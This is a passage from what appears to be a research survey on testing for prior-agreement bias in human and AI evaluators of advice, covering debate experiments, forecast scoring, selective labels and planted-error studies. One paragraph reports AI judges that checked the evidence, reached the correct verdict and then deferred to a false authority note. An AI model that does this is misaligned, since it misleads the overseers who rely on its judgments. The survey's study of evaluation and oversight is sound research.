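Debate helped these judges keep correct answers, but they abandoned wrong ones no more often than with a single consultant. The correct side won 87% of the time when the judge already agreed with it and 43% when the judge did not, a gap twice as large as under consultancy. Knowledge could explain some of this gap, since a judge who knows the answer is more likely to stay right when someone argues for it. Still, a correction for prior-agreement bias should help people give up mistaken views, and on this evidence debate did not. Among judges of both kinds who began at least 70% confident, debate corrected 33.3% of wrong answers and consultancy 41.9%, although that difference could easily be due to chance.

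Rahman and colleagues also looked for an effect of belief by comparing the accuracy of the two camps. They calculated an odds ratio by dividing mainstream judges' odds of being right by sceptics' odds, so 1 means equal accuracy. The ratio was 0.70 under consultancy (95% confidence interval 0.42 to 1.10) and 1.10 under debate (0.71 to 1.71). They conclude that debate equalises performance across the camps.

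The interval for the odds ratio after debate, 0.71 to 1.71, is too wide to rule out bias. Sceptics were right 69% of the time after debate, or odds of about 2.2 to 1. A ratio of 0.71 would put mainstream judges at 61%, and a ratio of 1.71 would put them at 79%, so either camp could have a sizeable advantage. The difference under consultancy was not significant either, and neither was the change from one format to the other (ratio 1.55, interval 0.87 to 2.74). A non-significant result doesn't prove there is no bias, because the consultancy result was also non-significant despite gaps of 15 and 30 points between congenial and uncongenial advice.

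Even a precise ratio of 1 would not show that a correction had worked, because it compares groups of people rather than kinds of advice. Two groups that favour their own side equally strongly can be equally accurate if the facts support each side equally often. To show that a correction has worked, experimenters need an estimate of the gap between congenial and uncongenial advice whose interval fits inside a margin fixed beforehand, as in equivalence testing.

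### Judges who start from a false belief

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, measured priors on a broader question than the one under debate. They wrote items on ten technical subjects that few people know well, such as supersonic aircraft and images of black holes. Each of the 507 participants first chose between a true and a false general statement, such as that humans have, or have not, built reliable supersonic aircraft. About half chose the false one. Participants then chose between two specific statements, such as that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, or that it funded research and lost interest. They then read a debate or questioned a single consultant, with Claude Opus 4.5 in both roles, and chose again. Other participants also discussed the question in groups, or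 answered a question on a related subject after the debate.

| | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True general belief | 61.7% right | 70.2% right | 60.4% right | 58.3% right |
| False general belief | 20.0% right | 44.4% right | 37.5% right | 34.4% right |

These results are more favourable to debate. Among people who held the false general belief, 13 of the 36 who began with the wrong specific answer switched to the right one, while only 2 of the 9 who began with the right answer switched away. But most of this group still chose the wrong statement. The two belief groups ended 26 points apart after debate and 24 points apart after consultancy, although the debate groups had started much further apart. Each group had fewer than 50 people, so the 26-point gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 6 to 45 points.

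Carro and colleagues balanced the beliefs but did not assign them, so knowledge could again explain the result. This is a bigger problem here because the true general belief supports the true specific statement in every item, so correct advice fits the beliefs only of people who already have the basic fact right. A better set would include some items on which a false general belief supports the right answer.

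The researchers also combined the judges' answers, as a trainer would, by grouping judges who had read the same debate into 72 panels of three and taking a majority vote. This raised accuracy from 43.1% to 62.5%. After the debate, panels in which most members held the true general belief were right 83.3% of the time, compared with 41.7% for the others. This gap was 42 points for panels and 26 for individual judges. Voting removes scattered errors but strengthens shared ones, so a panel's label can be more accurate overall than an individual's and still depend more on who the judges are.

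With model judges, experimenters can assign the prior. Carro and colleagues used each judge's instructions to tell it what it believed, and ran the same debates once with the true belief and once with the false one, so that only the belief differed. Debate raised the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4, an older Anthropic model, from 91.4% to 93.4% with the true belief and lowered it from 13.1% to 8.1% with the false one, widening the gap from 78 to 85 points. Consultancy narrowed the gap from 81 to 54 points, mostly because accuracy with the true belief dropped from 92% to 75%. Since a format can narrow the gap by making judges with true beliefs less accurate, a test of a correction should report accuracy alongside the gap.

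Other models behaved differently. With the false belief, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2% and lowered GPT-5.2's from 16.7% to 5.6%. It is also unclear whether these judges actually held the beliefs they were assigned. Their instructions told them to answer authentically from the assigned perspective, but to revise it if the debate gave them good enough reasons. A model that kept giving wrong answers may have been playing the assigned role. Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o judges the demographic details and COVID-19 views of their human participants. These judges reached 78.5% accuracy after debate, compared with 69.8% for judges without a persona. Carro and colleagues suggest that the two studies differ in how far the assigned beliefs overrode what the models already knew.

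### When the adviser supplies the prior

People often have no opinion on a question until they see an AI system's answer. They may then treat that answer as their own prior and look for evidence to support it. In Recchia and colleagues' main experiment, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. For each question, they gave a probability for the two possible answers, then revised it after seeing GPT-4's answer, knowing that GPT-4 was right most of the time. They then spent about 20 minutes checking the answer online and gave a final probability. GPT-4 was right on 36 questions and wrong on 12.

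Seeing the answer raised people's confidence in it, and so did their own research, even on the questions GPT-4 got wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research was of some use. Several participants said they had taken a lack of contrary evidence as confirmation. One had found "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI".

The rise on wrong answers looks like an error by the Bayesian standard. For a person who judges evidence correctly, the likelihood ratio in favour of a false answer averages exactly 1, so the odds on that answer should stay the same on average. Recchia and colleagues found a rise in the log odds, which should have stayed level or fallen on average, because the average of a logarithm is never more than the logarithm of the average. However, the 12 questions may have been ones where the easily found material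 misleads everybody. A comparison group that researched the same questions without seeing GPT-4's answer would show how much of the rise came from that answer.

The correction in this experiment was a list of research questions, also written by GPT-4, to help people check its answer. The list did not help, as people who received it were right 73% of the time and those who did not were right 74% of the time. Accepting every answer would have scored 75%. For the items GPT-4 answered incorrectly, experts judged that only 39% of the suggested questions would lead a non-expert towards the truth.

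Showing people arguments for both answers worked somewhat better in a preliminary study with 192 people. In *Confirmation bias*, a longer version of the same work, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) report that reading both arguments before talking to the model improved accuracy on questions where the model was wrong, but gave no overall advantage. An average over all the questions would have hidden this improvement, which occurred where deferring to the model leads people to wrong answers.

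In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) used a simpler method to plant a prior in AI judges. The judges had tools for checking whether another AI agent had completed its task, but they were also given a false note, attributed to an authority, with a preliminary verdict. Across four judges and five datasets, the note overturned up to 40% of the verdicts a judge would otherwise have got right. In most of the reversals by two Claude models, the judge checked the evidence, reached the correct conclusion, and then deferred to the note. Some trust in an authority is reasonable, but these judges had already gathered decisive evidence that the note was wrong. Simple countermeasures reduced the effect without removing it.

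### Known answers and contested questions

The main objection to all these tests is that a question with a known answer is unlike the questions for which developers need human ratings. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that people have the strongest priors on politically divisive subjects, which often lack an agreed truth. They therefore chose subjects where priors are weak. Rahman and colleagues chose a divisive subject, but their filter removed vague and time-dependent claims, which are common in policy memos. Some of the remaining claims have little to do with the dispute, such as one that men often have higher antibody levels than women after exposure.

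Tests on known-answer questions could understate or overstate the bias that remains on policy questions. Stronger priors may produce a larger agreement effect on policy questions, and a correction that works for weak opinions about black holes may fail for strong convictions about wages. But evaluators may also be more careful with a subject they know is controversial. Some disagreements also have no factual answer. An official who marks down a memo because it gives more weight to employment than to pay is expressing a priority, and no known-answer item can show whether that mark is fair.

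Experimenters can bring the two kinds of question closer together by asking questions with known answers about a contested subject. Banuri and colleagues did this with a minimum-wage table whose correct reading did not depend on what minimum wages actually do. For a four-cell version, experimenters would prepare tables that favour each side, attach memos that read them correctly or incorrectly, and give them to officials with recorded views. They could also test officials on the checkable parts of a real memo, such as whether it reports a cited study accurately. Officials who did well on those parts could still misjudge the whole recommendation, because that judgment also depends on how they weigh the parts.

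Researchers could also test whether the results carry over to policy advice by having the same evaluators judge known-answer items and, separately, pairs of policy memos that are identical except for a reversed conclusion. If the evaluators with the largest gaps on known-answer items also most strongly favour memos whose conclusions they already agree with, the known-answer test is measuring something relevant. If a correction shrinks the gap on known-answer items but does not change the preference between memos, developers should not rely on that correction for policy advice.

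Using models as evaluators adds a further difficulty, because they may have been trained on the answers. In Carro and colleagues' study, models with no assigned belief chose the right statement 79.6% of the time before reading any of the debate, compared with 48.5% for people. Questions with known answers therefore have to use invented cases, unpublished results or events from after the model's training ended.

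## What can be learned from advice whose outcome is known only later?

A later-resolved item is a test question whose answer becomes known only after the evaluator has given a rating, so nobody can look it up beforehand and no model can have memorised it. The question can also come from a real policy memo on a contested subject. But researchers have to wait for the answer, and some questions are never resolved.

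### From a memo to a score

Researchers begin by extracting forecasts that events can confirm or refute. "Employment among people under 25 will be at least as high in December 2028 as it is today" is specific enough if the researchers also name the official statistic they will check, whereas "A higher minimum wage will help poor families" is too vague. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) includes instructions for having a language model write forecasting questions of this kind. Each question needs a yes-or-no answer that someone can verify within a stated period. The people who choose the forecasts should not know the evaluator's views, because they could then pick one side's weakest predictions.

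The evaluator gives their own probability for each forecast, then reads the memo and rates it. Once the outcome is known, researchers compute the memo's Brier score, (p − y)², where p is the probability the memo gave and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose the official's congenial memo gave the employment forecast an 80% chance and the uncongenial memo gave it 30%. If employment fell, so the forecast was wrong, the congenial memo scores 0.64 and the uncongenial memo scores 0.09.

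With enough memos, researchers can test whether agreement still predicts the rating once they take the outcome into account:

R = a + b × A + c × (p − y)² + error.

R is the rating, and A is 1 if the evaluator's own forecast was on the same side of 50% as the memo's and 0 otherwise. The coefficient b is the difference in rating between congenial (A = 1) and uncongenial (A = 0) memos with the same Brier score. The Brier score measures accuracy in place of the labels "correct" and "incorrect" used in a four-cell test.

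Suppose an official rates 80 memos, each of which gives an 80% probability to a different event.

| | Event happened (Brier score 0.04) | Event did not happen (0.64) | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congenial | 7.8 (30 memos) | 7.2 (10 memos) | 7.65 |
| Uncongenial | 6.3 (20 memos) | 5.7 (20 memos) | 6.00 |

The regression gives c = −1 and b = 1.5. The congenial memos' forecasts were more accurate, but that explains only 0.15 points of the 1.65-point gap.

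### Good forecasts that fail

The remaining 1.5 points may still not be bias. An event with a true probability of 80% fails to happen one time in five. When it fails to happen, a memo with the correct forecast of 80% scores worse (0.64) than a memo with an incorrect forecast of 40% (0.16). A single outcome is therefore weak evidence of how good a forecast was.

Chance can also make an unbiased evaluator look biased. Suppose an official knows that each congenial forecast has a 75% chance of coming true and each uncongenial one 50%, and rates them 7.5 and 5 accordingly. The official cannot foresee which forecasts will come true, so within each group, those that do are rated no higher than those that fail. The regression then attributes the whole 2.5-point gap to agreement, although the difference in probability justifies all of it.

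Researchers can avoid this by asking evaluators, after they read each memo, how likely its forecast is to come true. They then compare averages:

residual agreement effect = (average probability − share that came true) for congenial forecasts − the same difference for uncongenial forecasts.

Luck tends to cancel out over many forecasts, and the knowledgeable official scores zero. If another official gave the congenial forecasts in the table 80% on average and the uncongenial ones 45%, the effect would be 5 − (−5) = 10 points. With 80 independent forecasts, the 95% confidence interval would still run from about −10 to 30 points, so a useful test needs far more forecasts. Like a truth-conditioned gap, a nonzero effect does not by itself prove that the evaluator reasoned badly.

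Brier scores are also hard to compare when questions differ in difficulty. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that someone who always gives the correct base rate will average 0.25 on events that happen half the time, but 0.0475 on events that happen 5% of the time. If uncongenial memos happen to discuss rarer events, their forecasts will look better. Researchers can reduce this distortion by subtracting the score a base-rate forecast would have earned on the same question.

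### Many questions about one event

Forecasts from policy memos often depend on the same few events. Paleka and colleagues give the example of someone answering questions in September 2024 about American politics in 2025. The presidential election affects many of the answers, so a forecaster who treats one result as certain will do very well or very badly on all of those at once. Similarly, one recession could make most of the optimistic forecasts in a set of minimum-wage memos wrong.

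Suppose the 80 forecasts concern eight events, with ten forecasts each, and the outcomes within each group of ten have a correlation of 0.5. The 80 forecasts then carry about as much information as 15 independent ones, and writing more questions about the same events would barely help. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing over several separate periods, changing both the forecast dates and the outcome dates. Recruiting evaluators from both camps also helps, because a recession that discredits one camp's favoured forecasts will tend to support the other's.

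Adding more AI evaluators may not help much either. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a study of forecasting errors in three language models, notes that if models from different companies make correlated errors, they function as a single source.

### Outcomes exist only for adopted policies

Many of a memo's forecasts describe what will happen if the government follows its recommendation. If the government does something else, these forecasts can never be checked. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this kind of difficulty the selective labels problem. In their bail example, researchers can see whether a defendant returns to court only if the judge released them.

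The problem is especially serious for prior-agreement bias, because officials are more likely to adopt advice they already agree with. Suppose a ministry adopts 70 of 100 recommendations it already agreed with and 30 of 100 it disagreed with. If 60% of the forecasts for the adopted policies come true in each group, the forecasts look equally accurate. But if the ministry had adopted every recommendation, the share coming true could have been anywhere from 42% to 72% in the first group and from 18% to 88% in the second. The few recommendations that the ministry adopted despite disagreeing were probably also unusually well supported.

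Lakkaraju and colleagues developed a method called contraction, which uses differences between human decision-makers to compare them with an algorithm. It suits bail or lending, where many officials decide many cases, but not a wage that one ministry sets for a whole country.

D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, explains a result by Ben-Michael and colleagues about trials that randomly give some officials AI assistance. Researchers can calculate exactly how much the assistance changed the weighted rate of wrong decisions, whatever weights they give the two kinds of error, even though they never see the outcomes of refused cases. For an AI system that made none of the live decisions, they can calculate only upper and lower bounds. Developers could use the same design to compare officials given a corrected adviser with officials given an uncorrected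 one. That would show whether the correction improved decisions, but not how much of the agreement effect remained in the ratings.

Conditional forecasts are an easier partial remedy. Each memo gives one probability for an outcome if the wage rises and another if it does not, so one of the two can always be checked. However, these forecasts do not isolate the policy's effect. If governments tend to raise minimum wages when the economy is strong, a forecast of high employment after an increase can be correct even if the increase caused none of it.

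### How people treat the outcome

The psychologist Philip Tetlock's research on political experts is a reason not to let evaluators revise their ratings after seeing what happened. In *Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics*, Tetlock collected experts' conditional forecasts on questions such as whether the Soviet Communist Party would keep power, then returned to the experts after events had seemed to confirm or contradict their forecasts. Experts who had been at least 80% confident were right only 45% of the time.

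Many experts whose forecasts were wrong defended the view behind them. They said that the predicted outcome had nearly happened, that it would still happen later, or that an unforeseeable shock had prevented it. Experts who had been right relied much less on such arguments. Tetlock had also asked the experts how likely each outcome would be if their underlying view was correct and if it was not, so he could use Bayes' rule to calculate how much they should change their minds. Those who were wrong changed their minds less than this. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), which covers 284 experts, Tetlock reported that those who explained events through one big idea were the most reluctant to revise their views.

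Some of these defences may have been true, since good forecasts do fail by chance. Tetlock's experiments with imaginary evidence are harder to explain by chance. He asked specialists to suppose that researchers had found new documents in the Soviet archives, and varied what the documents showed. The specialists were more critical of the research when the findings contradicted their views. Researchers testing a correction should therefore write rules in advance for settling each question, and have someone other than the evaluator apply them.

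An outcome can also mislead evaluators who have no strong view. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, asked 20 undergraduates to rate the thinking behind 15 medical decisions on a scale from −3 to 3. In one case, a physician chose a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. The students gave the decision an average rating of 0.85 if the operation succeeded and −0.05 if the patient died. Across all the matched cases, success raised the rating by 0.70 points.

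Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart-operation cases with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. Ratings of the decision differed by 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations between good and bad outcomes, and still differed by 0.64 among people who said outcomes should not count.

Outcomes are sometimes relevant to the quality of a decision because, as Baron and Hershey explain, a bad result can be evidence that the decision-maker knew of a high risk. They ruled out this inference by telling participants the probabilities. Readers of a policy memo seldom know the probabilities, so they may be right to revise their opinion of it a little after seeing the outcome. But if developers trained an adviser on ratings given after the outcome was known, they would partly be rewarding luck.

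*RLHS* (2025) proposes something close to this, in which evaluators see simulated consequences of an answer before they judge it. The paper proves that as the simulation extends further into the future, their feedback approaches that of someone who could see every consequence. The proof assumes that the better an answer's consequences are for evaluators, the more likely they are to choose it. The method could help with answers that only sound good. For a minimum-wage memo, though, the simulation would have to assume how wages affect employment, which is what the two sides disagree about.

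### Trials and replications

In a randomised policy trial, researchers observe what happens both with and without the policy, which removes the selective labels problem for the people in the trial. If they also collect predictions before the results are known, they have most of what a test of evaluators needs. The Social Science Prediction Platform, a website where researchers post studies for others to forecast, has collected predictions from more than 4,700 people. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) analyses 53,298 forecasts for the 100 projects posted between 2020 and 2024. Results were available for 66 of them.

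DellaVigna and Vivalt found that forecasters overestimated treatment effects on average, although the average forecast was a good guide to which effects would be larger. They also found that expertise in the field did not improve accuracy and that more confident forecasters were less accurate. To test a correction, researchers could add two memos to each project, one predicting a large effect and the other a small one, and have forecasters rate both before the results are known. The forecasting platform shows that collecting predictions is practical, but its forecasts alone do not show how people would rate advice.

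The forecasters' optimism could distort such a test. If most evaluators expect large effects and most trials find small ones, the memo that contradicts the evaluators' expectations will usually be right. A correction that penalised all agreement would then look successful. Researchers therefore need enough trials in which the optimists are right.

Policymakers have shown the same optimism. *Toward an Understanding of the Political Economy of Using Field Experiments* describes a trial in which small financial incentives did not significantly increase participation in college savings accounts. Policymakers had expected the programme to do better, but they adjusted their views when they saw the evidence. *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (Vivalt and Coville, 2023) reports experiments with the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. Participants, who included researchers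 as well as policymakers, changed their beliefs more after good news than after bad news and paid relatively little attention to how uncertain the results were.

Replications of published studies can supply more questions, often about unrelated subjects. A memo might cite a finding, and before another team repeats the study, evaluators could judge how likely the finding is to hold up. The researchers would have to define a successful replication carefully, because replications sometimes change the original design. Aiyer and colleagues, for example, changed Baron and Hershey's design so that participants no longer saw both outcomes, and called their study a "close to far" replication. Even a successful replication would show only that the finding is reliable, not that the policy based on it will work.

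### Waiting, or reusing old questions

According to Paleka and colleagues, the gold standard is to wait for open questions to resolve, but this can take months or years. With AI evaluators, researchers can instead use old questions and try to restrict the model to what people knew at the time. This often fails. The model may have seen the answer in training, and search engines return later information despite date limits. Sometimes the choice of question gives the answer away. For example, researchers could score a question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100 in 2025 only because the answer was already no. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 10% of the questions in one forecasting dataset were trivial for similar reasons.

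*The Oracle's Fingerprint* used 568 resolved questions and flagged 27.1% of them as probably leaked because all three models answered them correctly and with extreme confidence. Removing them left 414. Some of the removed questions may have been easy rather than leaked, but removing them is still safer for a test of prior-agreement bias, since a model that has memorized the outcome may rely less on its prior and appear unbiased.

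Language models can now reduce the work of live tests by extracting forecasts from memos and checking the answers, but they still need supervision. Paleka and colleagues judged that over 90% of the questions in one dataset generated from news reports were too specific for anyone to have asked beforehand, such as whether police would find a body in a trash can on a particular street. In another project, automated answer checking had an error rate of 1 to 5%. A practical test would use many short-term forecasts, such as next quarter's employment or a programme's first-year cost, and add long-term ones as they resolve. But evaluators may be less biased about next quarter's figures than about the long-term effects central to the political argument.

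### The policy that nobody tried

Even if researchers can eventually check every forecast about an adopted policy, they will not know whether that policy was better than the one the government rejected. A memo recommending a higher minimum wage might correctly predict that the poorest workers will earn 3% more and that youth employment will fall by 1%, but the poorest workers might have gained more from a tax credit.

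A randomised trial could compare how the two policies affect participants, but it would not settle how to weigh lost jobs against higher pay. A correction could therefore remove the agreement effect from evaluators' judgments of forecasts while leaving it unchanged in their judgments of the recommendation.

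## Do evaluators miss planted errors in advice they agree with?

A planted error is a mistake that experimenters insert in a memo to see whether the evaluator finds it. They know the mistake is there even if nobody ever learns which policy was best, so they can use it to test for prior-agreement bias. They write two versions of a memo that use the same reasoning but start from mirror-image findings and reach opposite conclusions. They plant the same errors in both and randomly give each evaluator one version. If evaluators find fewer errors when they agree with the conclusion, they are probably reading such advice less critically, which is the uneven scrutiny that Edwards and Smith described.

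### Finding more errors or complaining more

An evaluator who objects to everything in a memo they disagree with will flag the planted errors along with much that is correct. Experimenters therefore need versions of both memos with the errors corrected, to measure how often evaluators object to the same passages when nothing is wrong with them.

Suppose evaluators object to 60% of the faulty passages in uncongenial memos and 40% of those in congenial memos. In the clean versions, they object to 30% and 20% of the same passages. Then

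difference in detection = (60 − 30) − (40 − 20) = 10 points.

Half of the original 20-point difference came from evaluators' lower threshold for complaining about advice they disagreed with, not from a better ability to detect errors in it. Both halves lower the ratings of that advice, but a fixed adjustment to the ratings can offset only the extra complaints. Debate is better suited to addressing the errors evaluators overlook in advice they agree with.

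*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) gives an extreme example of why clean versions matter. AI judges checked the work of AI agents that handled patient records. When the judges saw only an agent's final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct cases, and they flagged cases with a hidden error no more often. If the test had included only cases with errors, the judges would have seemed to catch more than half of them.

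People can show a milder version of the same pattern. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), participants checked labels suggested by an AI system. Those with a low opinion of AI corrected more of the mistakes but also changed more of the correct labels. They were still more accurate overall. However, the study concerned attitudes to the adviser, not agreement with its conclusions.

### Reviewers who prefer positive results

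In *Testing for the Presence of Positive-Outcome Bias in Peer Review*, Emerson, Warme and colleagues (2010) planted errors in a report of an invented trial and had reviewers for two orthopaedic journals assess it. The trial compared ways of giving antibiotics around surgery in 3,308 patients. The report had two versions, identical except that one treatment led to fewer infections in the positive version and there was no difference in the other. According to Science News' *Journal bias*, both contained the same five subtle errors in the same places. The researchers randomly assigned each of 238 reviewers to one version, and 210 returned reviews.

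| | Positive version | No-difference version |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended publication, both journals | 97.3% | 80.0% |
| *Journal of Bone and Joint Surgery* | 98% | 71% |
| *Clinical Orthopaedics and Related Research* | 97% | 90% |
| Average number of planted errors found, out of five | 0.41 | 0.85 |
| Average score for the methods section | 8.24 | 7.53 |

Reviewers found twice as many errors when the trial showed no difference, and they scored its methods section lower even though the wording was the same. Neither result is likely to be due to chance.

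The figures for the separate journals come from a summary the team presented at the Peer Review Congress, a conference on scientific publishing. The difference in recommendations was statistically significant only at the *Journal of Bone and Joint Surgery*, and the researchers suggested that the journals' reputations might explain this. But the odds ratios, 20.4 (confidence interval 2.6 to 161.7) and 3.4 (0.6 to 18.2), are very imprecise, so the journals may not really differ.

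This experiment tests a preference for positive results, which is similar to prior-agreement bias but distinct from it. Doctors were still debating which antibiotic treatment was better, and the researchers did not group reviewers by what they believed. A reviewer who thought the extra antibiotics were useless would have agreed with the no-difference version. Reviewers may also have found a positive result more interesting or useful to publish, whatever they had expected.

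The experiment also didn't include versions without planted errors. Reviewers of the no-difference report were more likely to recommend against publication, and may have listed more criticisms to justify that recommendation. A longer list would include more of the planted errors even if the reviewer had read no more carefully.

### Reviewers who defend a theory

*Publication Prejudices* (Mahoney, 1977) came closer to testing prior agreement, but the error in the experiment was accidental. Mahoney sent an invented study to 75 reviewers for the *Journal of Applied Behavior Analysis*, which promoted behaviourist psychology, and received 67 reviews. The study asked whether children who had been rewarded for solving puzzles lost interest once the rewards stopped. Critics of behaviourism said they would, and behaviourists mostly denied it. Mahoney reversed the result by swapping the rewarded children's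 data with data for children who had played with the same puzzles without rewards.

On a scale from 0 to 6, reviewers gave the methods an average of 4.2 when the results supported behaviourism and 2.4 when they contradicted it. Their publication recommendations averaged 3.2 and 1.8, respectively. Both groups read the same methods section, which contained a mistake that Mahoney had overlooked. It described eight children divided into groups of three, which is impossible, and the tables showed twelve. Only 3 of the 12 reviewers who read the supportive results pointed this out, compared with 10 of the 14 who read the contrary results.

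The difference between 25% and 71% is striking, but it comes from very few reviewers. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.047, and the result would not have been significant if one more reviewer of the supportive version had noticed the mistake.

In two other groups in the same experiment, the difference went the other way. These reviewers read ambiguous results with a discussion that interpreted them either for or against the behaviourist view. Seven of the 13 reviewers who read the supportive interpretation noticed the mistake, compared with 4 of the 14 who read the contrary one. Across all four groups, 40% of reviewers given congenial manuscripts noticed it, compared with 50% of those given uncongenial ones. Combining the groups may not be a fair test of Mahoney's hypothesis, since reviewers disliked the ambiguous manuscripts whichever way the discussion went. Still, the full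 data are much weaker evidence of a difference in detection than the two most striking percentages.

Mahoney also inferred the reviewers' views from the journal they worked for. The sample included no critics of behaviourism, so the experiment could not show whether the mistake was easier to notice beside one set of results. Recruiting both supporters and critics would solve this, because each version would then match the views of some evaluators and contradict those of others.

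### When ratings and detection come apart

More recent results suggest smaller effects. For *The effect of manuscript characteristics on quality assessment of scientific manuscripts*, Augusteijn, Wicherts and colleagues (2026) asked 800 psychology academics and students to rate a study from its abstract. Ratings depended on sample size but not on whether the result was statistically significant. Discover magazine reported that earlier experiments on peer review, including a 2010 experiment at a medical journal, had generally found larger effects than a later preregistered experiment in psychology.

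Augusteijn and colleagues also put a statistical reporting error into some of the abstracts, and it made no difference to the ratings. Some respondents may have noticed the error and thought it trivial, so we can't conclude from the ratings that everyone missed it. To learn whether evaluators find an error, experimenters have to ask them to list errors as well as give a score.

Ratings can also change while detection stays the same. HealthDay's *Reviewers More Likely to Accept Single Blind Manuscripts* describes a trial in which 119 reviewers read a manuscript with or without the names of its prestigious authors. When the names were visible, 87% recommended acceptance, compared with 68% when they were hidden, and reviewers rated the methods higher. The number of planted errors that reviewers detected did not differ, although the researchers had predicted in the trial's registration, *Testing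 for the Presence of Authorship Bias in Peer Review*, that the names would make reviewers less likely to detect them. A correction could therefore pass a planted-error test while evaluators still, for other reasons, gave higher marks to advice they agreed with, so experimenters should also compare the two versions' ratings.

### How few errors reviewers find

Even experienced reviewers miss most planted errors. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (2008), Schroter, Black and colleagues sent 607 reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ* three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors in its methods. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, before any training, and 2.71 and 3.0 in the later two.

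The researchers had randomly assigned some reviewers to a short course or a self-taught package. On the next paper, the two trained groups found 3.14 and 2.96 major errors, compared with 2.13 for reviewers without training, but this advantage had disappeared six months later. The trained groups also recommended rejection more often (92% and 84%, compared with 76%). Because every paper contained errors, the training could have made reviewers more observant, more severe, or both.

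Low detection makes bias hard to measure. *BMJ* reviewers also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 1.9 errors on the first paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*. Suppose researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half an error between congenial and uncongenial versions of such a paper, at the usual 5% significance level. The number of reviewers they need for each version is

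n = 15.7 × SD² / difference² = 15.7 × 3.61 / 0.25 ≈ 227.

Showing that a correction has halved this difference takes far more reviewers. Researchers must compare the gap among corrected evaluators with the gap among uncorrected ones, which doubles the number required in each group. They must also detect a difference of a quarter of an error instead of half, which multiplies the number by four. They would need about 1,800 reviewers in each of four groups, or more than 7,000 in all, and clean versions would add to that total.

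Researchers can reduce these numbers by giving each evaluator several memos and comparing their results on the ones they agree with and the ones they don't. They can also choose errors of moderate difficulty. In the usual signal detection model, detecting the same shift in threshold takes nearly twice as many evaluators when about 10% of them find an error as when about half do. Reviewers in the antibiotics experiment found only 8% of the errors in the positive version and 17% in the other, so those errors were harder than ideal.

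Planted errors can also be too easy to find. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), researchers inserted 100 errors into ten psychology papers, but discarded their first set because AI models found them too easily. They got better errors by deleting key clauses as well as altering text. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), most systems detected more errors as the errors became more blatant. The strongest systems caught 57–73% of the subtle errors, while the weakest missed nearly all errors of any severity. A set of errors that suits one evaluator may be useless for another, so experimenters should first try the errors on evaluators similar to those they plan to test.

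### Errors in AI-written advice

Researchers now often plant errors in AI output, but they usually vary something other than agreement. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists experiments in which people received wrong AI answers with warnings, explanations or politer wording. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) looked at agreement more directly. Each of 800 participants read an AI model's explanation of whether the behaviour in a picture and short text was morally acceptable. They said whether the reasoning contained an error, then how far they agreed with the verdict and how much they trusted the system.

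| Reasoning | Participants who reported an error |
|---|---|
| Clean | 15.5% |
| Missing step | 39.4% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% |

Participants who agreed more with the verdict were less likely to report an error (a correlation of −0.29). Among those who read flawed reasoning, people who missed the error rated their agreement at an average of 4.08 out of 7, compared with 3.30 for people who reported one.

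Prior-agreement bias would produce this result, but finding an error is also a good reason to agree less with a verdict. Participants stated their agreement after they had read the reasoning and looked for errors, so the experiment cannot separate the two explanations. Park and colleagues say that their findings do not show that agreement reduces attention. They could have tested this directly by asking for participants' own verdicts beforehand and then randomly assigning the AI model's verdict.

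Confident wording also made errors harder to find. Participants reported errors in 40.5% of confidently worded explanations and 50.4% of hedged ones, although their agreement with the verdict barely changed. If one version of a policy memo is worded more confidently than the other, evaluators may miss more errors in it for that reason alone.

Researchers can run thousands of trials cheaply with AI evaluators. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) combined three kinds of planted error with prestigious or obscure author affiliations, after checking that reviewers could detect the errors. Researchers could use the same design but replace the affiliations with conclusions the evaluators agree or disagree with. They would have to give the evaluators a prior or measure the one they already have.

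### A test with one policy memo

A memo for the labour ministry might describe an invented trial in which a lottery decided which of 20 towns would raise their minimum wage. In one version, household incomes then grew faster in the towns that raised the wage than in the others, and the memo recommends a national increase. For the other version, the experimenters swap the labels on the two groups but keep all the figures the same, and the memo recommends leaving the wage alone.

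| Planted error | What the memo says | What the evaluator can check |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic slip | Average household income in the faster-growing towns rose by 7% | The memo's table shows a rise from £14,000 to £14,700, which is 5% |
| Misread source | A survey found that 62% of households in those towns felt better off | An attached extract gives 62% of households that replied, and only a quarter did |
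| Unsupported causal step | The decision about the wage caused the faster growth | A footnote says that a large factory opened in several of those towns that year |

None of these errors depends on whether minimum wages work. The clean versions give the rise as 5% and report the survey's response rate, and their footnote says similar factories opened in both groups of towns. All three errors make the memo's case look stronger than it is. This matters because an official who favours a higher wage might quickly notice a slip that understated its benefits.

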